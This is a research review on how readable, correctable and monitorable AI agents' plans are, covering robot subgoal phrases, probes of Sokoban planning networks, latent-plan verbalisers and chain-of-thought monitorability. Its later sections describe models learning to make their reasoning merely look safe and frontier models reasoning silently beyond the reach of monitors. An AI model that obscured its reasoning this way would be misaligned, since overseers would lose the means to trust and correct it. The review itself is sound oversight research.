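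The frozen worker shifts much of the burden to human labour, because each recorded episode needs one person to give instructions and another to follow them. Prover-verifier training needs only problems with known answers, not human judgements of legibility, though testing the result took up to four hours from each of the 75 participants. Zhang, Liang and colleagues replaced human labellers with language models, which wrote the first examples and scored the alignment of the reasoning. This saves labour, but the standard for good reasoning then comes from a model rather than a person.

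### Reasoning that reads well but isn't faithful

Rewards for readable text may teach a model to write text that only looks right. A language-consistency reward counts words, and a verifier scores how convincing a solution is. Neither measures whether the text reflects what determined the model's answer. A model could keep the reward by writing a clear, conventional explanation while reaching its answer another way. Readers would then be falsely confident that they understood the model, which might be worse than knowing they couldn't read its text.

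Kirchner and colleagues make a related distinction between checking whether an answer is right and knowing what process produced it. Their legible solutions let a reader do the first. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the solver's text, even though its reasoning may differ. Being able to check the answer may be enough for a maths problem, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it. A robot's plan is different, because someone who wants to predict or correct the robot has to know what will actually guide its movements.

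The problem can arise even when nobody rewards the reasoning directly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to make its reasoning look safe. Safe-looking reasoning can then make safe-looking outputs more likely, so training reinforces it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a reward aimed at this weakness. The reward favours reasoning that is informative about the model's output, and the researchers found that the reasoning became a more faithful account of the final action. Rewarding length alone worked much less well. In several environments it made the reasoning longer and harder to monitor, and in one run copying accounted for almost all of the monitor's detections. But reasoning can be informative about an action without causing it, as with the masked driving policy.

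The frozen-worker design has an advantage here because the worker receives the manager's command as an input. But the worker also sees the scene and may sometimes act on that regardless of the command, as the robot often did in the two-bowl experiment by Cercola and colleagues.

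## How well people can understand, correct and steer an agent through its plan

Most of the experiments so far tested agents that worked without human help. When a person is present, a readable plan could also improve results by helping them notice a mistake and step in. This depends on how well people understand the plan and on whether the agent responds to their requests.

### The traces that models learn from and people dislike

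Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what people think of a reasoning trace with how much a model learns from it. They used CoTemp QA, a set of questions about events that overlap in time. Each question comes with a list of facts about a person, and answering it takes only one or two of them. The researchers prepared four kinds of trace:

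- Raw traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while answering the questions. The researchers kept only those that led to a correct answer.
- Summaries of the raw traces, each under 100 words, by the language model GPT-4o-mini.
- Explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the question, R1's trace and the answer.
- Correct traces, which a program built by picking out the relevant facts.

They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of trace and tested them on 950 new questions. Separately, they recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind. Each person read five questions with the model's answer and one kind of trace, rated the traces from 1 to 5, and then rated how hard the task had been.

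| | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

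The paper calls these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.46, so they are presumably averages.

Training on raw R1 traces produced the most accurate model in every case except Qwen3-8B, one of the four tested, but people rated these traces lowest. They rated the correct traces highest, though these were among the least useful for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training traces for performance alone and write separate explanations for users.

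The result may have more to do with length than with clarity. R1's traces are often very long, while the summaries had a strict length limit. A long trace is tiring to read, but it also gives a model more text to learn from and more computation before it answers. Separating the two effects would have required clear and muddled traces of the same length. The researchers also trained on deliberately incorrect traces, which were about as unhelpful as the correct ones. As in the maze experiments, a trace's correctness seems to have mattered little.

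The ratings are also opinions. Nobody had to predict an answer or find an error, and a person who strongly agrees that a trace is easy to follow may still misjudge what the model will do next. The "faithfulness" question was about whether the trace fit the facts, not whether it determined the model's answer, which a reader couldn't have known. Even the raw traces scored slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people found them laborious to read but could understand them.

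The study's task is also narrow. A program can write a correct trace by copying out one or two facts, so there is little to plan and nothing to carry out. The study gives good reason to doubt that the best training text is also the easiest to read, but it doesn't test subgoals that guide an agent through a long task.

### Predicting what an agent will do

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes tests to use alongside people's opinions. Researchers would show people a situation and an explanation, then ask for the agent's next action, final goal or current subgoal. Answers about the subgoal are the hardest to mark because the paper identifies no objective way to determine an agent's "true" subgoal. This is easier with a hierarchical agent because researchers can record the subgoal the manager sent to the worker, although the worker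 may not have followed it.

People can understand a plan in one sense and not in another. *Explicability?* (2018) distinguishes between legible plans, whose early steps reveal the goal, explicable plans, which match what the observer expects the agent to do, and predictable plans. Suppose a robot sets off down a corridor that leads only to the kitchen, where it could take either of two equally short routes. Its goal is obvious, but nobody can tell which route it will take, so its plan is legible without being predictable. The paper also mentions agents that choose a less efficient plan because people can predict it more easily.

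*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) describes a direct test with 108 people, who first learned the rules of a game similar to Zelda. They then saw pairs of images from before and after the agent acted, and chose which of five sequences would take the agent from the first image to the second. Half of them chose among sequences of low-level actions. The other half chose among sequences of higher-level capabilities that an algorithm had discovered in the agent, and they found it easier to work out the agent's behaviour correctly. Part of this advantage may come from having fewer steps to check, since one capability can replace many actions.

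Researchers can also find readable subgoals in an agent that never used any. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, looked for states on an agent's route that are hard to avoid. They simulated the agent making some random moves from a state s and then following its policy to the goal. The importance of the state is

I(s) = number of trials in which the agent passes through s again / number of trials

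In a building with only one door between the start and the goal, an agent that wanders back from the doorway has to return to it, so the doorway has high importance. A spot in the middle of an open room has low importance because the agent can go around it. The method picks out points where importance drops below a threshold and explains those that the user seems to have misunderstood. Participants considered the results good summaries of the agent's route.

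The method leaves the agent's policy unchanged, so these subgoals cannot lower its success rate, and they describe the agent's route without having influenced how it chose that route.

### Spotting bad advice in a restaurant game

The best evidence that subgoals help people make decisions comes from Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. They asked 105 novices to run the kitchen of a simulated restaurant and deliver each meal on time. A planning program, presented as "Manager Molly", recommended the next action in one of three ways:

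- The action alone, such as "Chop the tomato."
- The action with everything it might be useful for, such as "Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal."
- The action with its subgoal, such as "Chop the tomato for the salad meal."

Molly's advice was always right for some players, while about 15% of it was wrong for others. A seventh group had no adviser. Each group had 15 people.

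When the advice was unreliable, all three kinds of player followed good recommendations at similarly high rates, but players who saw the subgoal avoided more of the bad ones. This difference was statistically significant in one of the two games where the researchers measured it. Listing every possible use of an action didn't help in the same way, so the benefit came from knowing which meal the program was working toward, not simply from having more text.

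Everyone then played a final game without advice. Players who had seen subgoals finished closer to schedule than those who had received unreliable advice with no explanation. This was true even when their adviser had also been unreliable, so they seem to have learned something about the task from the explanations.

The choice of errors probably made subgoals look more useful. To create bad advice, the researchers replaced the right action with one needed for a later meal. If the advice names that later meal as its subgoal, a player who knows which meal is due first can see the mistake at once. A mistake within the right meal, such as cooking an ingredient before chopping it, would be harder to spot from the subgoal.

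The subgoals were also accurate by design, because Das and colleagues defined them in advance and used a search to match each action to its meal. A trained agent may state a subgoal that has little to do with its action, and a player who relied on that subgoal could reject good advice. The experiment also measured how well people performed with the program's advice. In the robot studies that follow, the robot does the task and a person steps in when something goes wrong.

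### Correcting a robot in words

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that chooses a short phrase before each movement, such as "move arm forward" or "close gripper". As in the household robot of Black and colleagues, the same network acts as both manager and worker. Here the worker receives the task as well as the phrase and the camera image, so "move arm left" can mean moving an oatmeal packet over a bowl in one scene and fitting a lid onto a jar in another. A program derived the phrases from recordings of the robot's movements, so nobody had to write them.

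An operator who sees the robot going wrong can press a key and type a different phrase. The robot then follows that phrase instead of its own, and the operator can hand control back at any time. The display can show the robot's current phrase, so the operator can see what the robot is about to do.

The researchers tested eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, with ten trials each:

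| | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| RT-2, a similar robot model without phrases | 25% |
| RT-2 after training on corrections by remote control | 13% |
| RT-H | 40% |
| RT-H after training on typed corrections | 63% |

RT-H succeeded nearly every time when a person corrected its subgoal phrases live. This is the strongest case for readable subgoals improving performance, because the operator can only help by knowing what each phrase will make the robot do. The comparison with uncorrected runs also shows that the robot could usually carry out the right phrase and failed mostly because it had chosen the wrong one.

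The gain from 40% to 63% is more useful in practice because the robot keeps it after the operator has left. It took 30 corrected episodes per task. If we treat the trials as independent, the gain is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers retrained the robot only to choose better phrases. When they also trained it on the movements that followed each correction, success rose by only 9 points. Those movements came from the robot itself and were sometimes poor examples.

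It is less certain that words are better than remote control for teaching a robot. The 12-point fall in RT-2's success rate is only about two standard errors, and the two methods started from different models. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that people's remote-control movements differed too much from RT-2's earlier training data and that more rounds of correction might have helped. They don't report whether 30 ordinary demonstrations per task would have improved RT-H as much as 30 corrected ones.

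Correcting a robot in words can also be slower than taking the controls, for example when an operator types "move arm left" and the robot overshoots the bowl. After training on corrections, the robot got worse at one task, putting the oatmeal packet in the bowl. It often grasped the packet and then kept choosing "close gripper". Because the phrase was readable, the researchers could see the problem and suggest a follow-up correction, "move arm up".

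### The same movements as words and as numbers

RT-H also compares the same subgoals in readable and unreadable form, which is rare. In one version, the researchers replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number and trained the robot in the same way. With no operator involved, this version performed much worse than the one that used phrases, so the words helped the robot itself.

Replacing the phrases with numbers made them unreadable to people, but it also removed the overlap between phrases such as "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left". RT-H also started from a model that had already learned a great deal of language, unlike the TextCraft networks. Words therefore worked well as a code for this network, whether or not anyone read them.

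In a further version, a program sorted the robot's movements into 256 numbered clusters, which served as subgoals. These were unreadable too, but the robot performed only slightly worse on average than with phrases, and it did better on the two jar tasks, which were the hardest. The researchers think the clusters specified movements more precisely. Unreadable subgoals can evidently work well if they divide the movements in a useful way. In this comparison, the clearest advantage of words over clusters is that an operator can use words to correct the robot, which is hard to do with cluster numbers.

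### Interrupting a robot at work

An operator has to watch RT-H closely to correct single movements. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) lets people speak more naturally. If a robot clearing a table picks up a bowl and someone says "that's not trash", the robot puts it back down. A manager model takes the camera images and the person's words and gives the worker model a simple command, such as "pick up the cup". The manager issues a new command every second, or as soon as the person speaks.

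To train the manager, the researchers divided recordings of the robot into steps lasting one to three seconds. They used a language model to write what a person might have said to prompt each step. "Pick up the KitKat", for example, could follow from "Can you get me something sweet?" A manager trained without these invented remarks ignored clarifications and included ingredients the user had ruled out.

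The researchers tested the robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the person's request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy averaged over 40% higher than that of a version with GPT-4o as the manager. A robot without a manager didn't respond to remarks made during the task. Training it on the same invented remarks didn't solve this, which suggests the separate manager mattered as well as the data.

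When a human expert typed the commands, the worker carried them out almost flawlessly. By contrast, the household robot of Black and colleagues did better with its own subtasks than with a human expert's. In both cases, the choice of command had a large effect on the result.

Shi and colleagues measured responses to the original request and to later remarks together, so their results don't show how much the corrections alone improved success. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) reports the two separately in a smaller test. A real robot made the right first choice in all eight trials and then followed a correction, such as a request for a different tool size, in six. Eight trials are too few to give a reliable rate.

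### Good corrections that don't help

An accurate correction can still fail to improve what a robot does. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model watched failed attempts at simulated tasks and wrote corrections for the next attempt. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that the robot could in principle have carried out all 50. But publicly available robot models recovered from fewer failures with the corrections than when they tried again without them. Models that the researchers had enriched recovered from about as many with or without them.

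Comparing corrections with plain retries is important because robots behave somewhat randomly, so some failed attempts would succeed the second time without a correction. An experiment that measured only success after a correction would overestimate how much corrections help.

Advice can also make a robot perform worse. In *RoboThink* (2026), an AI agent watches a robot and explains what is going wrong. Adding the agent's correction to the prompt of a strong robot model lowered the success rate under a random drift from 42% to 16%. *RoboThink* instead trained the robot's action module to use the agent's feedback. The agent could also control the robot directly, but GPT-6 Astra then took 2.1 minutes per success and used more than a million tokens per episode.

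Training probably explains the difference from RT-H and Hi Robot, which both learned from many examples of how a short command corresponds to a movement. A model trained only on task descriptions such as "put the spoon on the towel" may not have learned to use a correction such as "your last grasp was too far left", even though people can read both equally well.

### Steering through numbers and through words

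Cercola and colleagues compared written and latent plans as ways of telling a robot what to do. In their simulated task, the robot faced two identical cubes and an instruction that did not say which to pick up. The researchers used the robot's plan to specify one of the cubes, then recorded which one it picked up.

The latent plan was a short vector specifying the target. A generator starts from random numbers and turns them into a plan over several steps. To request a cube, the researchers changed the direction of each step from v to

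v + w∇ log q(y | z)

where z is the unfinished plan, y the requested cube and q a classifier's estimate of the probability that the plan leads to that cube. The term ∇ log q points towards plans that the classifier considers more likely to do so, and w determines how strong the push is. In a related test, increasing w raised the share of attempts that matched the request from 48% to 94%. Pushing the robot's movements directly in the same way brought no reliable improvement.

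For the written plan, a separate model that reasons in words chose a cube and passed its decision to the same worker. The researchers also tried giving the worker the instruction directly as text. They repeated the comparison with three trained versions of the worker:

| How the request reached the worker | Effect of the request on which cube the robot took | Share of attempts with a successful grasp |
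|---|---|---|
| Latent plan | +0.54 | 0.33 |
| Written plan | +0.02 | 0.50 |
| Instruction as text | +0.18 | 0.13 |

An effect of 0 means that the researchers' request did not change how often the robot took each cube. The written plan therefore had almost no influence on which cube the robot took, although the robot grasped more reliably with it. When the researchers sent opposite requests through the two kinds of plan at once, the latent plan determined the cube in all 240 attempts.

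The latent and written plans differ less in how often the robot picked up the requested cube than these figures suggest. If the robot responded similarly to requests for either cube, it picked up the right one in roughly 25% to 30% of attempts with the latent plan and about 25% with the written plan. The main difference was in how often it took the wrong cube, which happened in fewer than 10% of attempts with the latent plan and about 25% with the written one. The latent plan is therefore better for a user who would rather have no cube than the wrong one.

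The researchers trained the model that generated the latent plan for this task but left the model that wrote the plan in words unchanged, so the latter may have chosen the wrong cube. RT-H's worker, by contrast, had been trained on the phrases that operators typed. The result therefore doesn't show that words are a poor way to steer robots in general.

The latent plan in this comparison was also partly readable, because the researchers had designed its three coordinates by hand and an engineer could work out which cube they specified. In another test, they used a two-number plan that a network had learned from recorded movements without cube labels. Requests through this plan raised the share of matching attempts from 50% to 78%, and the researchers found no significant difference from the hand-designed coordinates. This is better evidence that people can steer an agent through a plan they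 can't read.

The experimenters issued all these requests themselves, in simulation. A real user would need an interface that turned a choice, such as clicking on a cube, into an adjustment to the plan. People could then steer the robot without understanding its plan. But they still couldn't tell from two learned numbers that the robot was about to take the wrong cube, whereas the restaurant players could tell when the advice named the wrong meal.

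## Observations of trained models and the plans they do or do not state

Nobody can tell by looking at two learned numbers which cube a robot is about to pick up, but a program that has learned what such numbers correspond to might. Researchers have used such programs to find plans inside agents that never state one, with the most success in small networks that solve puzzles or follow simple routes. With the largest language models, people still depend mainly on the reasoning the model writes, and recent models can solve much harder problems without writing any.

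### How a probe works

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. Researchers look for a plan by recording the activations while the agent works and training a probe to predict part of the plan from them, such as which way the agent will push a box. If the probe predicts accurately on new episodes, the activations contain information about the plan.

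However, a probe may compute the answer itself rather than read it from the network's activations. For example, Othello-GPT is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes could still recover the whole board from its activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board from the moves.

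Researchers can reduce this risk by using a linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, or by trying the same probe on an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the nonlinear Othello probes failed on an untrained network, so their success did depend on something the trained network had learned. Plans are also difficult to test for because a probe that predicts one action at a time can often predict the next one by continuing in the same direction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a probe that avoids this problem by predicting the agent's whole route at once.

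A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers check for this by changing the activations that encode the information and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. When they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent has no manager and no separate component for predicting the results of its actions, and nobody trained it to state a plan.

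The researchers guessed that a planning agent would track, for every square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). Arrows drawn on the board from these values show a route for the agent and a route for each box.

For each value k, the probe calculates a score

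l_k = w_k · g

where g is the set of 32 activations for the square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. The prediction is the value with the highest score. With five values, the probe has only 160 weights, which leaves it little capacity to plan by itself.

The agent never visits many of the squares, so a probe could look accurate by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used macro F1, which averages a separate score for each of the five values. If "never" were the right answer for 90% of squares, such a probe would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 0.19. By this measure, the researchers' probes did far better than similar probes that received the board itself. The activations therefore contained something that the agent had worked out and that a linear rule could not easily get from the board.

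In the decoded plans, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, its plan during the wait increasingly matched its later behaviour.

To test whether the plan guided the agent, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, changing g to g + w_k, and added the weights for the right direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random weights of a similar size. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

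| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, presumably because they disturbed the plan for the short route, but their effect varied widely between sets. The probe's weights worked more often in every case. This agent therefore had a plan that people could read and that influenced its moves, although its training had not rewarded it for being understandable.

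### Reading the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a network of the same design and found that its plan could be read directly. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number shows which way a box or the agent will move from that square.

They tested this by erasing what channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Part of this difference could come from erasing more channels, so they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

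They then changed the activations to make the agent take a different action. For box movement, this worked 86.3% of the time using the channels, compared with 82.5% using a probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, which would explain how a probe can predict a plan well but be a poor guide to which activations affect the agent's actions.

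The network builds its planned routes a little at a time through particular connections. Understanding this process let researchers improve the agent's planning as well as predict its moves. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when they strengthened these connections by a factor of 1.4.

The researchers also found that the path channels don't record how long a route is, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training. The agent prefers short routes because they link a box to a target before longer routes do. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Someone who only watched the agent play would probably have assumed it was counting steps.

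The account is incomplete, since the researchers could not recognise a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. Sokoban is also a favourable case because the activations have the same layout as the board, so a plan shows up as a map. A language model's activations have no such obvious layout.

### Subgoals in models that learn by prediction

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looks for subgoals in models trained, like language models, to predict what comes next. The models learned from recordings of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order, either in a grid world or as a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained what each expert observed and did, but not where it was going.

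A linear probe could nevertheless predict where an expert in the grid world was heading, and its predictions improved as the expert moved. To see whether the model could act on this information, the researchers trained a controller for each place, which changes the activations e in one layer to e + Ue, where U is a learned matrix. When they switched on the controllers in the right order, the model completed sequences that were longer than those it had trained on and in new orders. Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, but probes could still identify the subgoal well close to the output.

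These controllers had learned from recordings labelled with the correct subgoals, so they may have supplied some of the skill themselves. The researchers then tried to find the subgoals without labels. They added a second network, the metacontroller, which describes the current controller by a code z and updates it by

z_new = βz̃ + (1 − β)z_old

where z̃ is a proposed new code. When β is near 0, the old controller stays in place, and when β is near 1, a new one replaces it. Nobody told the metacontroller when an expert changed subgoals, but after training β jumped to nearly 1 at almost exactly those moments. This worked only if the underlying model had already learned to predict actions and the researchers then froze it. If they trained both networks together, β usually jumped once at the start of a sequence and never again.

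The codes made a large difference on tasks where the agent earned a reward only for completing a whole sequence. When the pretrained model chose individual actions, it completed the sequence about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. The agent instead practised by choosing codes, each of which took it all the way to a particular place. If a task required visiting four places in order, with eight to choose from, random choices would succeed once in 8⁴ = 4,096 attempts. With codes, the agent achieved a high success rate, while the other methods compared failed to learn within a million episodes.

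This agent needed subgoals to learn, but the subgoals did not have to be readable. Its codes are rows of numbers. The researchers could match them to instructions such as "go to blue" because they had designed the tasks and knew where the experts were going. The experts also pursued only a few distinct subgoals, which may have made the codes unusually easy to tell apart. Evidence from large language models is more limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead, but only over a single line of text.

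### Probing a robot's latent plan

Lei and Shan tried to find out what their robot model AVA-VLA stores in the latent vector it updates before each action. They trained probes to predict the position of the robot's hand, the state of its gripper and its progress towards the current subgoal.

| Version of the model | Error in hand position | Gripper state, accuracy | Subgoal progress, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
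| No latent reasoning | 2.71 cm | 89.1% | 0.58 |
| Latent reasoning without reinforcement learning | 1.94 cm | 92.7% | 0.73 |
| Full model | 1.39 cm | 96.2% | 0.84 |

R² is the share of the variation in progress that the probe's predictions account for. Reinforcement learning made the vector easier to decode, although ease of decoding was not part of the reward.

The first two measures are weak evidence of a plan. The model receives the robot's joint positions and gripper state as inputs, so the probes may only have shown that the vector preserves them. Progress is more relevant, but a probe could partly infer it from the arm's position, because a robot holding a cup above its destination has nearly finished. Bush and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving comparison probes the raw input, and the same comparison here would show how much the latent reasoning adds. None of these tests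 changes the vector to see whether the robot responds. Lei and Shan write that the probes don't fully explain each decision.

People can sometimes read only one property of a latent subgoal. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) describes a planner trained so that subgoals that take longer produce larger changes in its latent state. An observer could use the size of the change to estimate how long the agent will spend on a subgoal without knowing what the subgoal is.

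### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect. Bush and colleagues tested for two facts about each square and found both. If the agent had also tracked something nobody thought to test for, the arrows would have looked just as convincing. A method that needs no labels, such as the metacontroller, reduces this problem, but someone still has to work out what each code means.

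It can also be hard to tell whether an error comes from the agent's plan or the probe. The decoded Sokoban plans often had small errors, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. The agent may not have planned that push yet, or the probe may have missed it. A high average score doesn't show which happened in a particular case. The score may also come mostly from ordinary episodes, while a person supervising an agent cares most about the unusual ones in which it is about to fail.

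Changing the activations gives stronger evidence, but only about the situations researchers test. In the network Taufeeque and colleagues studied, for example, the channels for the agent's own movement affect its next action only when it isn't pushing a box.

### Turning latent plans back into words

A verbaliser goes further than a probe and describes a latent plan in sentences. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, built one for a robot model that replaces about 250 tokens of written reasoning with six latent vectors. A teacher model first writes five reasoning traces for the same situation, and a reward identifies the best and the worst. The robot model then produces its vectors z, and training reduces

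L = −log σ(0.1 × (A_best − A_worst))

A_best is how much the vectors raise the verbaliser's log-probability of writing the best trace, and A_worst is the same quantity for the worst trace. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss therefore falls when the vectors make good reasoning more likely than bad reasoning. The researchers freeze the verbaliser for this stage so that it can't adapt to any private code the robot model might develop.

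Training the vectors to be translatable seems to have helped the model. It averaged 52.8 on three benchmarks of questions about robot tasks, compared with 48.5 without the loss used for this training. But that loss also carries information about which reasoning is better, and the gain may come from that information.

The robot's movements depend on other vectors, which represent the planned path of the gripper, and not on the verbaliser's words. Huang and colleagues say that the verbaliser occasionally produces "plausible but inaccurate descriptions", but that these don't affect what the robot does. They can still mislead a person who reads them. If the verbaliser describes the robot as having a secure grip on a glass, a successful lift doesn't show that the description reflects the robot's plan, and an operator who corrects the description doesn't change the robot's movements. Anyone who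 wanted to use such descriptions to supervise a robot would first need to measure how often they match what it does next.

### How much frontier models write down

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations argued that when AI systems reason in human language, people have a unique opportunity to check the text for signs that a system intends to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

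AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that the models it studied were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. It also reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning works better than monitoring its actions alone, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, the advantage over monitoring only actions and outputs can be large.

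The warning about fragility has also held up. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

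One of these properties is a model's need to write in order to solve hard problems. AISI measured it with maths problems that models had to answer without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had reached only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

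The test measures what a model can do without writing out steps, which may differ from what it does when it is free to write. It also covers maths problems with a single answer, not long tasks where an agent must react to new events. Still, it shows that a lack of written steps no longer means a model has done little reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where this ability comes from. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

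perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining works by reducing this uncertainty, so the ability to reason silently grows with ordinary progress in pretraining, and a developer can't easily prevent it without also making the model worse at prediction.

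Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without written steps. A model that can carry out a longer chain of calculations internally would have less need for written steps. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Some researchers conclude that developers should protect readable reasoning while they still have it, because it is useful now. Long tasks also give an agent a reason to write, because it has to keep intermediate results somewhere. The robot that had to count its button presses did so from a written record that people could also read. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes the legal argument that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny.

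The AISI figures are the most direct evidence against relying on this approach for long, since the time a student would need for the hardest problems that models could solve silently rose nearly sevenfold. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. The essay predicts that written reasoning will keep getting harder to monitor.

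Readable text can also fail to affect the agent's next action, as with the driving model that braked the same way whatever sentence it displayed. The case for readable reasoning is therefore strongest when an agent needs its text as memory over a long task, and weaker for a quick choice between two cubes, which a model can make without writing anything.

### Explaining separately

Bhambri and colleagues recommend giving users separate explanations, because people disliked the raw traces, even though training on those traces usually produced the best models. Kim and Lee's translator did something similar for maths solutions with almost no loss of accuracy. A reader can check such a solution without knowing how the model found it.

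A robot's plan has no such independent check before the robot moves. The reader of a separate explanation has to trust that it describes the plan. Huang and colleagues' verbaliser shows that a fluent description can be wrong without affecting the robot.

Huang and colleagues suggest training the verbaliser to describe the scene more accurately. That would remove some errors, but an accurate description of the scene can still give the wrong reason for an action. A more direct test of whether the explanation tracks the plan would be to change the latent plan so that the robot reaches for a different object, and then check whether the explanation names the new object.

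### Reading the internals

Reading a network's internals has an advantage over reading what it writes, because a network can't act without its activations but may be able to act without writing. This makes the approach attractive as more reasoning moves into vectors. In *When to Re-Plan*, Chadha (2026) notes that latent reasoning gives up a legible trace in exchange for speed and flexibility. Chadha's model solves visual puzzles using subgoals that are directions in a latent space. It did better when each subgoal lasted for several steps than when it was replaced at every step, and Chadha showed this without decoding any subgoals. Researchers can go on improving such agents without learning what the subgoals mean, so anyone who wants to understand them will need tools for reading vectors.

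In the Sokoban studies, researchers used these tools to read an agent's plan and change it, and the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. They did not have to make the agent any less successful to do this. They also found a mismatch between the training reward and how the agent chose routes, which a written plan might not have revealed.

None of this work includes a comparable account of a frontier model. Even a detailed study of the small Sokoban network left some channels that nobody could interpret. In large language models, Brauer and colleagues could read most of the calculations hidden behind filler tokens, but could rarely steer the model to an exact answer by changing them. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI has no promising backup if written reasoning stops being informative, but that the company is investing more in other methods.

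Developers can combine these approaches, and Korbak and colleagues recommend using written reasoning alongside other safety methods. A robot could state its next subgoal while a probe estimates the same subgoal from its activations. If the stated subgoal involves the plate and the probe's estimate involves the cup, an operator can't tell which is right but has a reason to stop the robot before it moves.
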